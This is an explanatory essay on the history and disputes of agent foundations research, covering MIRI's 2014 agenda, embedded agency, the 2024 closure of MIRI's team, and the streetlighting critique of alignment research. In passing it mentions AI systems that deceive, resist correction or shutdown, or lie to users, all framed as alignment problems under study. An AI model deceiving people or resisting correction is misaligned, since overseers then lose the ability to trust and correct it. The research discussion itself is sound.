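# Judgements on the change of direction in agent foundations research

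## What agent foundations set out to do and how the research changed direction

Agent foundations is conceptual and mathematical research into what agents are and how they reason. Its purpose is AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems pursue aims that are good for people. The independent researcher Vanessa Kosoy told Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that an agent is a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses those models to build long-term plans. Her description covers humans and possible aliens as well as software.

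The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, began agent foundations research in about 2013, using mainly logic and decision theory. Kosoy and others later turned to different mathematics, such as learning theory. Meanwhile, many more people took up alignment by studying the neural networks that companies were building. Participants still argue about whether either change was for the better.

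### The original program

MIRI presented its plan in December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The report itself, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* by MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014), began with three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it receives, specifying good goals formally, and making sure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Reliability offered the most problems that the researchers could start on immediately, and they divided it into four questions.

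- How should an agent form beliefs about a world that it is part of? Existing theories placed the agent outside the world and let it watch through a single channel.
- What makes one action better than another? A deterministic program will take exactly one action. To compare that action with the alternatives, it has to work out what would happen if it did something that it will not in fact do.
- How should an agent handle uncertainty about logic and mathematics? Someone may know every gear and ramp in a complicated machine and still not know where a ball will come out, because working it out takes too long. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it believes.
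- How can an agent trust a successor more intelligent than itself? It cannot check every action in advance, since a successor whose every action it could foresee would not be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

The agenda also covered corrigibility (an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) and value learning (working out what people want).

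Soares and Fallenstein looked for problems that allowed immediate progress, that few others were studying, that would help with aligned systems in particular rather than intelligent systems in general, and that people could not safely leave for later AI systems to solve. They expected to understand a powerful system's behaviour only if they first understood the problem it was meant to solve, and they used chess to explain why. The tree of possible moves is far too large to search completely, but until Claude Shannon described chess in terms of trees and backtracking in 1950, nobody had the concepts needed to explain why a practical shortcut should work. MIRI wanted to develop similar concepts for general intelligence.

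Researchers started with formal logic because engineers already use it where they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, and an agent about to rewrite itself might need the same kind of assurance. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent, sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that relies on such a system therefore cannot simply argue that its successor reasons in the same way and must be sound. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that practical agents would eventually need probabilistic reasoning instead of pure logic, but said that many of the same obstacles had already appeared in early probabilistic versions.

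### An agent inside the world it models

The program's best-known restatement replaced the list of topics with a single idea, embedded agency, which is the problem of describing an agent that is part of, and smaller than, the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), the first part of an illustrated series, appeared in October 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gathered the argument into one paper.

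MIRI's researchers compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so a complete model of that world would have to include her, down to the last detail of her mind. However clever she is, she cannot hold such a model because, as MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains, her model of herself would have to be as big as she is, leaving no room for anything else.

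This matters because the standard account of learning depends on such models. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a collection of complete hypotheses about the world, gives each a prior probability, and raises the probability of those that predict well. In AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, the hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating the agent's observations. A program $\ell$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler worlds count for more. AIXI is a theory of an agent like Alexei, bigger and more powerful than any of the worlds it considers, and no computer could run it.

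Some of the theory still holds when the true world is missing from the collection. If a hypothesis starts with prior probability $p$, the reasoner's total prediction error, measured on a logarithmic scale, exceeds that hypothesis's error by at most $\log(1/p)$. But much else fails. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the reasoner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, its probabilities may not match the frequencies of events, and its picture of cause and effect may be wrong. They argue that Emmy faces problems of a different kind from Alexei's, which a better approximation of AIXI would not solve. They do not object that AIXI is too slow to run, since a theorist can learn from an ideal that nobody could build.

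Choosing an action also becomes strange, as a small puzzle from the paper shows. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code, and it looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. Suppose there were a proof of the sentence "if I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing". The agent would find the proof and take the five. The first half of the sentence would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent does not take the ten, and in logic any "if" statement with a false premise is true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove that a sentence is true if provable can also prove the sentence. So the proof exists, and an agent of this design, given enough time to search,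 takes the five dollars.

Demski and Garrabrant sorted the difficulties into decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Robust delegation included the earlier problem of the trusted successor, along with corrigibility and value learning. Subsystem alignment was a new heading, and it concerns an agent whose internal searches produce other agents with their own goals.

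### From logic to other mathematics

The redirection of foundational research from logic and decision theory towards other mathematics had no single date. In July 2016 MIRI gave the 2014 report its current title, which includes the words "agent foundations", to distinguish it from a second agenda about machine learning systems. MIRI described the two agendas as different approaches with a fair amount of overlap. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, an entry in a personal wiki, MIRI dropped the second agenda when two of its researchers left. Kosoy published the first account of her own program in 2018, the year the embedded agency series began, so work on the older and newer mathematics overlapped for some time. MIRI later shifted its main effort from research to public outreach and policy.

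Kosoy's program is the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to define aligned agents and prove things about them with the tools of statistical and reinforcement learning theory. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, starts from AIXI and works through its defects. A central notion is regret, the reward that a learner loses by comparison with the best policy it could have followed. For a learner acting over $T$ steps,

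$$\text{regret}(T) = \text{expected reward of the best policy} - \text{expected reward of the learner}.$$

A regret bound is a proof that this loss stays below some limit in every environment of a given class. If the loss grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and in that sense the learner has learned what it needed to know.

Researchers sometimes used the new tools on the same questions. One defect on Kosoy's list is that a realistic agent cannot assume that its hypotheses include the true environment, which is Emmy's problem in the terms of learning theory. Her answer, infra-Bayesianism, allows hypotheses that describe only part of how the world behaves and has the agent plan for the worst case among the possibilities they leave open. On the podcast AXRP (2021), she said that her theory also solves a very large class of the decision problems that MIRI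 had written about, with full mathematical rigour. Her example was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put money in a box or left it empty, depending on its forecast of what the agent will choose.

John Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis is that many different minds will form the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. According to Shallow Review, an online survey of alignment work, researchers in this area seek a theory of how systems learn concepts and how one system's concepts translate into another's. Soares and Fallenstein raised an earlier version of this question in the 2014 agenda, where they asked how an agent told to make diamonds could find "diamond" in a model of the world written in quite different terms.

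Singular learning theory deals with models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour, and researchers apply it to neural networks. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights behaves the same with weights 2 and 3 as with weights 1 and 6. The theory connects the geometry of these equivalent settings with what a model learns. *Learning Theory*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for research on the wider question of how the course of training and a network's built-in tendency towards some solutions over others shape its behaviour in new situations.

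Computational mechanics is a theory of the smallest model that predicts a process as well as possible. It treats two histories as the same state whenever they lead to the same forecasts. Researchers use those states to say what a trained predictor should represent internally.

### Two changes under one name

People who discuss the "change of direction" may mean the redirection just described or the alignment field's larger move from foundational work to prosaic alignment. Prosaic alignment is research that assumes advanced AI will be built with methods much like today's deep learning. For example, a prosaic researcher might train a language model to refuse dangerous requests and then test how easily users get around the training, which doesn't require a definition of an agent.

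Some researchers have made one of the two changes without the other. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, works with dynamical systems (the mathematics of states that change over time) and the theory of computation. Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, leaves decision theory and game theory aside, partly because MIRI had already covered them fairly well and partly because they never interested him much. That makes him part of the redirection, but he also declines to train neural networks or prove theorems about particular architectures, because far more people do this than do agent foundations. His remark is an insider's impression with no count to support it, but it describes the move to prosaic alignment from the point of view of someone who did not make it. Kosoy did not make it either. She told Petillo that her program does not focus on deep learning because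 nobody has a good mathematical theory of why it works.

Singular learning theory and computational mechanics deal with general mathematical questions, but alignment researchers apply both to trained networks, which prosaic researchers also study. Someone who knows the redirection mainly through these two lines of research could easily mistake it for part of the move to prosaic alignment.

A judgement about one change may therefore be wrong about the other. For example, the success of deep learning drawing researchers away from the old questions is a natural explanation for the growth of prosaic alignment. But it explains the learning-theoretic agenda poorly, because that agenda took up several of the old questions and did not turn to deep learning. Similarly, the claim that formal logic was the wrong tool for describing agents explains why Kosoy or Altair would choose other mathematics,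 but it is no reason for a theorist to give up theory for experiments on chatbots. Someone can accept that claim and still believe that alignment needs more foundational research, with better tools.

The term "agent foundations" adds to the confusion because it has a narrow and a broad meaning. MIRI's staff have used it narrowly, for work on the 2014 agenda and on embedded agency, which covers mostly the same problems plus subsystem alignment. By 2023 other researchers were using it for any conceptual or formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment, and were expressly distinguishing this from the older MIRI style based on decision theory and logic. Kosoy uses the broad meaning when she tells Petillo that the term covers MIRI's proof-based models, later work on logical uncertainty and her own program. Altair also uses it broadly, to include the study of what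 an ideal agent should do, which systems are agents at all, and how to design agents that are safe or limited in principle.

The redirection was a departure from agent foundations only in the narrow sense of the term, since in the broad sense only the move to prosaic alignment left the field. The claim that agent foundations has stopped can therefore be roughly right about the team that coined the term, because MIRI no longer makes this research its main work, but wrong about the subject. In a later note to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy reports active research in several directions and more open problems than people to work on them.

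## MIRI's decision to stop, and whether the work failed or ran out of time

MIRI parted with its agent foundations team in June 2024, about eleven years after making the subject its main research. In December 2020, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that a different research project had "largely failed", and that statement is easily confused with the 2024 decision.

### What MIRI's leaders announced

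According to MIRI's history, its leaders became more concerned in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they started some engineering-heavy research alongside the existing program. MIRI did not publish the part that Soares cared about most. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he described it as an attempt to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that trains today's neural networks. By the end of 2020, neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in this project to keep it as their main work.

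Soares did not know whether the work had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. He added that alignment researchers work to a deadline, so they should drop a project that moves too slowly and look for one that could still shape the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

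In the same update, MIRI chose Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, both agent foundations research, as its most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as one of several ways to divide up a situation. When a forum reader wrote that MIRI was giving up on its approach to agent foundations, a MIRI employee replied that it was scaling back only the directions begun in 2017.

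MIRI's later accounts make this distinction less sharply. Its website now says that in 2020 the leaders lost confidence that MIRI's "existing research directions" would produce results in time, and those directions seem to include agent foundations. The agent foundations team did not shrink in 2021 and 2022, but MIRI did not try to expand it. In a forum discussion after the 2020 update, a staff member said that Soares and Yudkowsky did see results from MIRI's research, but thought they were coming too slowly to make the difference between survival and extinction. The staff member warned that neither man had checked this wording. Even so, the comment suggests that doubts about the pace of agent foundations were several years old when MIRI closed the team.

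In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that the alignment field could progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public and politicians had turned out to be more willing to discuss the danger. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away, around 2032. One researcher said 52 years, but most said less than ten.

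Bourgon's update included a dissent from a colleague, Lisa Thiergart. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage over other organisations in the medium to long term, and she wanted that research to aim more at what regulators need. She suggested, among other things, using experience from agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for regulators.

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI wrote that as AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". The leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or letting it run independently with MIRI handling its finances, before they chose to part ways. They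 also praised the team's work as a true attempt at one of humanity's most important problems.

In the comments under the newsletter, someone answering for MIRI said that its leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The same person thought it was net positive for the research to exist, and expected MIRI to sponsor other alignment research in future. In December 2024, MIRI (2024) applied the complaint about speed to the whole field, writing that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". A year later, in its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) still reported a small amount of in-house technical alignment research.

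### Three meanings of failure

A research program can fail because its questions were wrong, because its method was wrong, or because its answers would come too late. One example is the problem of how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. If advanced AI systems never face anything like this problem, the question was wrong and even a perfect answer would be useless. If they do face it but formal logic cannot solve it, the method was wrong and other mathematics might do better. If someone will solve it in 2050 but dangerous AI arrives in 2032, the answer comes too late, even though neither the question nor the method was at fault.

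Demski plainly does not think the questions were wrong. He lost his job when the team closed, but wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he expected to continue roughly the same research, as several people inside and outside MIRI had advised. In his main program, tiling agents, he studies when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve properties that matter for safety. The program continues MIRI's earlier work on how an agent can trust its successor. He also hopes to learn when people can justifiably trust an AI system.

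Demski also plans to continue what he calls deconfusion, which is research that aims to help people think about a subject without talking nonsense, rather than to produce a tool or a system. He still regards confusion about concepts such as human values as the main obstacle to AI safety. But he criticises how MIRI worked. He thinks secrecy slowed the research considerably because it got none of the responses that published work gets, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He also never learned what was supposed to happen if the team discovered something good enough. He had good reason to defend his subject, particularly while asking for money to continue it, but his complaint about secrecy did not help his case for funding.

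Researchers outside the old team have also kept working on its questions. *AI for Agent Foundations etc.?*, a forum thread from March 2026, lists among recent work a paper by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter on the problems that embedded agency causes for universal AI, the kind of theory that Hutter began with AIXI. This shows that the questions interest people who had no part in MIRI's original choice of topics, though it does not prove that they matter for safety.

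Some critics do think the questions were wrong. One commenter doubts that theories of idealised agents have much to do with real systems, because the research has never produced testable predictions about existing AI. Another, commenting on the 2025 fundraiser, complained that Yudkowsky once expected AGI to come from symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules of reasoning by hand, and then switched to deep learning without changing his conclusions. This would be a serious problem if agent foundations had been a theory of hand-written AI. A MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI, and that his argument did not depend on it. The commenter later admitted to misremembering important details of some old exchanges with Yudkowsky. Their dispute was about whether AI is dangerous, so it is only indirect evidence about agent foundations.

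Kosoy mostly criticises MIRI's method. She believes that any serious approach to alignment needs mathematical tools for understanding agents, and that MIRI made important progress towards them but missed the chance to make much more. In her view, MIRI engaged too little with existing research, out of hubris, and looked for problems to fit its tools when it should have looked for better tools. She also blames poor organisation and an echo chamber in which the founders' opinions carried too much weight.

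She objects just as strongly to the way MIRI gave up. She argues that people know so little about AI and agency that they have good reason to be pessimistic, but that they should also be unsure about everything for the same reason, including how much time is left. She therefore calls MIRI's extreme pessimism overconfident. She also thinks that when the pioneer of the subject more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every similar approach was hopeless.

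Kosoy leads a rival program, which would benefit if people blamed MIRI's methods but remained confident in the subject. Her charge about existing research also fits that program, which builds on the established theory of learning. But she says that MIRI supported her work and never pressed her to keep quiet, and that she had mostly avoided such criticism while it was paying her.

Another commenter agrees with Soares and Yudkowsky that the work MIRI used to fund probably won't yield much, but doesn't extend that judgement to natural abstractions, singular learning theory, computational mechanics or the study of incomplete preferences (agents that sometimes have no ranking between two options). As far as this commenter knows, the two men had considered only the first of these. If so, their loss of hope is little evidence about the other three. But a general argument that time is short would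 apply equally to the new mathematics, unless it produces results faster than the old.

A commenter who co-wrote a paper on how agent foundations might be useful says MIRI stopped because it expected to run out of time. In this account, MIRI never planned to build a safe agent from decision theory. Its researchers were more like someone who takes high-school physics hoping to build rockets one day, knowing there is far more to learn first. Deconfusion went so slowly, and everyone had been so wrong about the basics, that once language models took off, MIRI no longer expected to understand enough in time.

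MIRI's staff have continued to speak well of the old team. Under the 2025 fundraiser, a donor asked how MIRI could tell that a project had succeeded. An employee, giving personal opinions, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The same employee said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee cited the team's influence on how people discuss agency, but named no result of its work that had made an AI system safer.

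MIRI stopped because it judged that the work would take too long, but that judgement depended on how MIRI had done the research. If secrecy and neglect of earlier mathematics slowed the research, then MIRI's progress over eleven years is a poor guide to how fast a better-run program could go. MIRI's leaders could reasonably have closed their own team on this evidence, but it gives other researchers much less reason to stop.

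### The argument from time

The argument from time is that if the research needs more years than are left before someone builds dangerous AI, its results will come too late, and the researchers should do something else. Both the time needed and the time left are guesses. MIRI's poll provides an estimate of the time left, but none of its announcements includes an estimate of the time needed.

David Manheim defended mathematical safety research against this argument in 2023, while MIRI still had its team. He pointed out that a short deadline for solving alignment assumes governments will fail to slow AI down. He also thought short timelines would make every approach less likely to succeed. That is true, but it helps his case only a little, because a short deadline hurts research that pays off in twenty years more than research that pays off in two.

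Manheim's argument about superintelligence is a stronger reply to the objection. Suppose that existing methods, together with regulation and human oversight, keep the first AGI systems under control for a decade or two. He expects those methods to fail on systems far more intelligent than people, so researchers would still need a deeper theory, and they would have those extra years to find it. This argument depends on a long gap between the two kinds of system, which would not exist if the first AGI systems quickly designed much smarter ones.

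Manheim also argued that foundational research can be useful before it is complete. Researchers who train and test neural networks are studying several problems that theorists identified years earlier, and theoretical arguments have influenced policy discussions at AI companies. He conceded that these connections may be "more conceptual than direct", and that mathematical work is unlikely to lead directly to safety within a few years. He argued for pursuing theory alongside more urgent work, which he said it would be foolish to neglect.

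He did not think theory was taking resources from anything more urgent. He wrote that research on the safety of language models was no longer short of money, and that good mathematicians are not always good at machine learning experiments. Demski's situation a year later is consistent with this, since a month after leaving MIRI he had no funding and was asking readers for monthly donations. This was only one researcher's experience, but it makes it hard to argue that money should move from theory to experiments.

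MIRI's own strategy raises another difficulty. Its leaders want governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. A reader of the June 2024 newsletter replied that the benefit of a pause is the chance to do something with the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not sponsor research on problems that somebody has to solve. Another reader proposed that the aim should be to maximise the product of the delay and the rate of useful discoveries:

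$$\text{discoveries before dangerous AI} = \text{years available} \times \text{discoveries per year}.$$

More time would not help if nobody is making discoveries. Bourgon had already limited the argument from time in the January 2024 update, where he described MIRI as pessimistic about technical research bearing fruit "if policy interventions fail to buy the research field more time". If policy fails, MIRI expects extinction whatever the theorists do. The research matters most if policy succeeds, but the argument from time is then at its weakest because researchers would have more time.

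MIRI's Soares and Yudkowsky believe that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment at all. They would use a pause to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. An organisation with limited staff may also be right to work for a pause first and do the research afterwards. The person who answered for MIRI under the newsletter said that it remained open to projects that would be valuable only if a pause happened.

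But a field takes years to build, so if a pause turns out to be short or fragile, only researchers who are already trained can make full use of it. A reader of the January update made this point about mind uploading, and it also applies to agent foundations. The reader who raised the pause objection observed that even the enhanced humans of MIRI's plan would presumably benefit from inheriting as much earlier work as possible.

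The research continued after MIRI closed the team, and at least one supporter came to see advantages in the split. This person had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that theorists should be ready for a period when AI systems could help them. After talking to the team, the supporter decided that the team would be better off raising its own money and setting its own agenda than staying in an organisation with little hope for its work, and the letter was never published. At that point the team had not yet agreed on a leader or a plan.

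### Whether AI systems can make the research faster

The research might also take fewer years if AI systems can do much of it. Demski was interested in this possibility but had found the models of early 2024 disappointing. *LLMs for Alignment Research* (Demski, 2024) compares asking them for help with programming and with technical alignment research. Their code was often wrong, but he could keep pointing out the faults until it worked. He found research a very different experience. In *What kind of alignment research do you hope to speed up anyway?*, a forum exchange about tiling agents, one participant thought that AI could help if it invented fewer fake proofs. The other thought that language models were nowhere near able to invent something like logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them.

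AI systems have since become much better at proofs. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving four of the six problems. One of the systems, AlphaProof, writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. More recently Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős with very little human help. Formal checking like AlphaProof's largely answers the complaint about fake proofs, because a researcher who states a conjecture in Lean does not have to trust the model that proves it.

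Some theorists already use AI in their research. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory*, an October 2026 post about people whose present and future selves work against each other, reports substantial AI assistance in developing the mathematics. *Automated Alignment Research, Abductively* reports that an AI research assistant, given two papers and a topic, produced four complete theory papers in about half an hour. It describes them as well reasoned, though not perfect. Neither compares the speed or quality of the work with what the same person could have done unaided.

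A more careful experiment comes from prosaic alignment. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in August 2026, gave AI agents ten alignment failures to correct, including deception. They measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{baseline score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{baseline score}}.$$

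The AI agents improved the models' safety scores without making the models less capable. On deception, their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers, still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and held up in an audit that tested the model's behaviour over several turns of conversation. This is good evidence that AI can do some alignment research. But the AI agents, unlike a theorist trying to define what an agent is, knew which failures to fix and could measure their progress with a score.

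In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Joe Carlsmith separates the two kinds of work in much the same way. He is most optimistic about automating alignment research that people can evaluate with experiments and formal methods. He expects the rest, which he calls conceptual, to be harder, and hopes that automating the easier research will help with it. Agent foundations contains both kinds. A computer can check the proof that a certain agent will take five dollars when it could have had ten, but not whether that agent was a sensible model of choice. Most of the disagreement about embedded agency concerns questions like the latter.

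This limits how much faster proofs can make the whole subject. Suppose that theorists spend half their time choosing definitions and half proving things about them. Even if AI made every proof instantaneous, the work would go only twice as fast. In general, if proofs take up a share $p$ of the time and AI makes them $s$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s},$$

which can never exceed $1/(1-p)$. The calculation may be too pessimistic, because fast proofs can help with definitions too. A theorist who learns within an hour that a definition leads to absurd results can drop it and try another, where the same discovery might once have taken months.

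AI may also shorten the time available. Demski's 2024 essay began with the worry that language models would speed up AI development without speeding up safety research nearly as much. Manheim raised a similar objection. He said language models might help with mathematical safety research, but he did not expect them to help it more than they helped AI development, so he would count the result as a net loss. On his view, even if AI speeds up proofs, it helps foundational research overall only if theory gains more from it than AI development does.

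The mathematical results and the alignment experiment leave open whether AI can choose the right concepts. One commenter suggested testing this by seeing whether mathematicians start using new concepts from a model's work in their own theories. The equivalent for agent foundations would be an AI system producing a definition of agency or trust that researchers then built on because it cleared up a confusion they had.

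## The charge that researchers choose problems because they are tractable

Researchers with plenty of time can still waste it by choosing problems they know how to solve over problems that matter. People in alignment call this streetlighting, after an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstractions hypothesis, accused most of the alignment field of streetlighting in his December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024). He was criticizing prosaic alignment, not mathematics. But someone could make a similar accusation against theorists, who may have moved from logic to learning theory, for example, because they could prove more theorems there.

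### What counts as streetlighting

Streetlighting is working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on, not because solving it matters most. One way to test for it is to ask what the researcher would do if she learned that the problem was just as easy but had nothing to do with alignment. A streetlighter would carry on, perhaps with a new explanation of why the work is useful.

Some sensible habits can look like choosing problems because they are tractable. One is solving an easy case first. Suppose the man knows that his keys are in the park and starts with the strip of grass under the lamp. Similarly, a theorist might study an agent with two possible actions before one with millions. She needs some reason to think that her answer will carry over to the larger case, and she should move on if it doesn't.

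Or suppose the man looking for his keys takes a metal detector into the park. He is using a method he knows well, which makes sense for keys but not for a scarf. A statistician who joins the alignment field and looks for the statistical part of an important problem is doing the same. She is streetlighting only if she judges a problem important because she can apply statistics to it.

The man might also misremember and believe that he dropped the keys under the lamp. Then he is wrong about what matters, and good evidence that he dropped them in the park should lead him to look there. The same evidence wouldn't change where the man in the joke looks, because he already knows he lost them in the park.

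Ease is still a good reason to prefer one problem to another when it is not the only reason. One commenter on Wentworth's essay had always sympathised with the drunk, because if the keys do happen to be in the light he has a chance of finding them. For any place he might search,

$$\text{chance of success} = P(\text{keys are there}) \times P(\text{he finds them if they are there}).$$

Suppose the keys have a 10% chance of being under the lamp and a 90% chance of being in the dark park. If he would find them 90% of the time when they are under the lamp, but only 5% of the time when they are in the park, then searching under the lamp succeeds 9% of the time and searching the park succeeds 4.5% of the time, so he should search under the lamp. The joke works because he knows the keys are not under the lamp and considers only how easily he would find them if they were.

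### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth's main argument is that a field will drift towards easy problems even if everyone in it acts in good faith. It starts from the premise that visible progress attracts people and money, because researchers who get results feel encouraged and stay, and funders who see results pay for more. Easy problems produce visible results sooner than hard ones, and nobody has a comparable measure of how much a result improves humanity's chance of survival.

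He illustrates this with two imaginary graduates, Alice and Bob, who have just joined the field. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question. After a few months Alice understands why ELK is so hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical governance. Bob has some small but concrete results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem likely to decide whether alignment succeeds.

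A small difference in how many people stay can reshape a field quickly. Suppose that 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year half of the first group and 90% of the second remain. After three years about 6 people are still working on hard problems and 36 on easy ones. If the yearly fractions who stay are $r_{\text{hard}}$ and $r_{\text{easy}}$, then after $n$ years

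$$\frac{\text{people on easy problems}}{\text{people on hard problems}} = \left(\frac{r_{\text{easy}}}{r_{\text{hard}}}\right)^n.$$

This example doesn't require anyone to choose a problem because it is easy. Bob takes up debate because it excites him, so by the definition above he isn't streetlighting when he starts, even though he ends up in a field that rewards streetlighting. Wentworth needs a second argument to show that individuals streetlight too, so he introduces Carol.

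Carol also studies ELK. She notices that sensor tampering may leave people unable to detect a problem, so they would have nothing to correct or train against. She wonders whether a solution could avoid relying on the sensors. Wentworth thinks she is now considering the real problem for the first time, but she sees nowhere to begin, and within seconds she flinches and returns to something easier. Afterwards she may justify this by adding a simplifying assumption and saying the problem is impossible without it, or by hoping that near-term AI systems will solve the harder version. Most often she never asks whether the easier work helps, because the people around her act as if it does.

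The evidence that real researchers behave like this is mostly anecdotal. One commenter doubted that they flinch, because the field rewards people for pointing out new difficulties. Another answered that a few years earlier researchers had openly said the real problems were too hard and they needed to eat and have friends. A third had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years and thought the vast majority did comfortable work with visible results. But someone who teaches problem-solving, and sometimes gets students stuck on purpose, found that they usually go quiet and seem to do their real thinking then. The story of Alice closely matches the experience of at least one researcher, who had worked alone and unfunded on the hard version of the problem for months at a time and burned out every time.

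Wentworth blames recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He thinks these clubs attract fairly ordinary science undergraduates, who lack the technical knowledge to see how to approach the hard problems. A commenter citing figures from MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, replied that only about 20% of its participants in the last four or so rounds were undergraduates, and that about half of those it accepts are working professionals. This weakens his account of who joins the field, but it affects the argument about Alice and Bob less, since professionals also need results and funding.

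Neither argument proves that the field is working on the wrong problems. Wentworth assumes that it is, refers readers to earlier essays for support, and accepts that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. His account of incentives explains how a field could go wrong without anyone noticing, but finding out whether this one did requires examining the research.

### Easy work that leads somewhere

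One commenter agreed that most prosaic alignment is streetlighting but thought that Wentworth was repeating a famous mistake. Older researchers in language and computer vision used to say that neural networks learned syntax without meaning, or had no model of the world, so building bigger ones could not be progress towards real intelligence. They were right that the networks often failed at simple reasoning, but wrong to conclude that a system that falls short of human intelligence is not a step towards it. The commenter added that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference do nothing to bring AGI closer, yet the field has advanced alarmingly fast.

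Wentworth replied that he objected less to the amount of bad work than to the fact that it spreads best. The commenter said this had been true of AI itself. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and the paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size, went almost unnoticed when it came out. If popularity was such a poor guide in AI, it is weak evidence of which alignment research is good or bad.

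Wentworth also proposed judging alignment work by whether it is general enough to stay relevant after researchers solve the rest of the problem, even though solving it will change several things in ways nobody can yet predict. For example, a filter might detect one chatbot's lies from a habit in its wording. A new training method could remove the habit and make the filter useless, but an explanation of how networks represent what they believe might still apply.

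The commenter suggested that interpretability, research into what happens inside trained networks, could pass this test. Wentworth agreed. He didn't count interpretability as prosaic alignment, and thought it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as long as it seems to have. He dismissed four other lines of research, including debate and experiments that produce examples of deceptive AI, as basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people, at least in any form he had seen. He then made an exception for singular learning theory, so his accusation doesn't cover all mathematical work on trained networks.

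This test improves on the story about Carol because nobody has to guess what a researcher was thinking. But it requires a forecast of how others will solve the rest of the problem, and such forecasts are hard. As the commenter pointed out, when GPT-2 appeared, nobody could be sure whether its invented news stories were a first step towards AGI or just an amusement.

One critic of the field believed that the researchers of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by working on one tractable problem after another, but worried that alignment has a deadline and depends on aspects of the mind that nobody has yet thought of. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from the deadline, arguing that if AGI is five years away or less, AI companies won't have time to adopt a completely new approach, so researchers should work with the methods the companies already use.

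### Whether anyone knows where the keys are

The example of Alice and Bob works only if ELK is as hopeless as Alice thinks and debate is as unimportant as Wentworth thinks. A commenter called these judgements massively overconfident. Theorists can sometimes prove that a whole class of solutions must fail, and then everyone should drop it. But nobody has proved this for ELK or debate. Existing objections describe the worst case, and a patchwork of imperfect methods might still work in practice. On this view, Alice may have given up at the first obstacle, and Bob may be right to continue.

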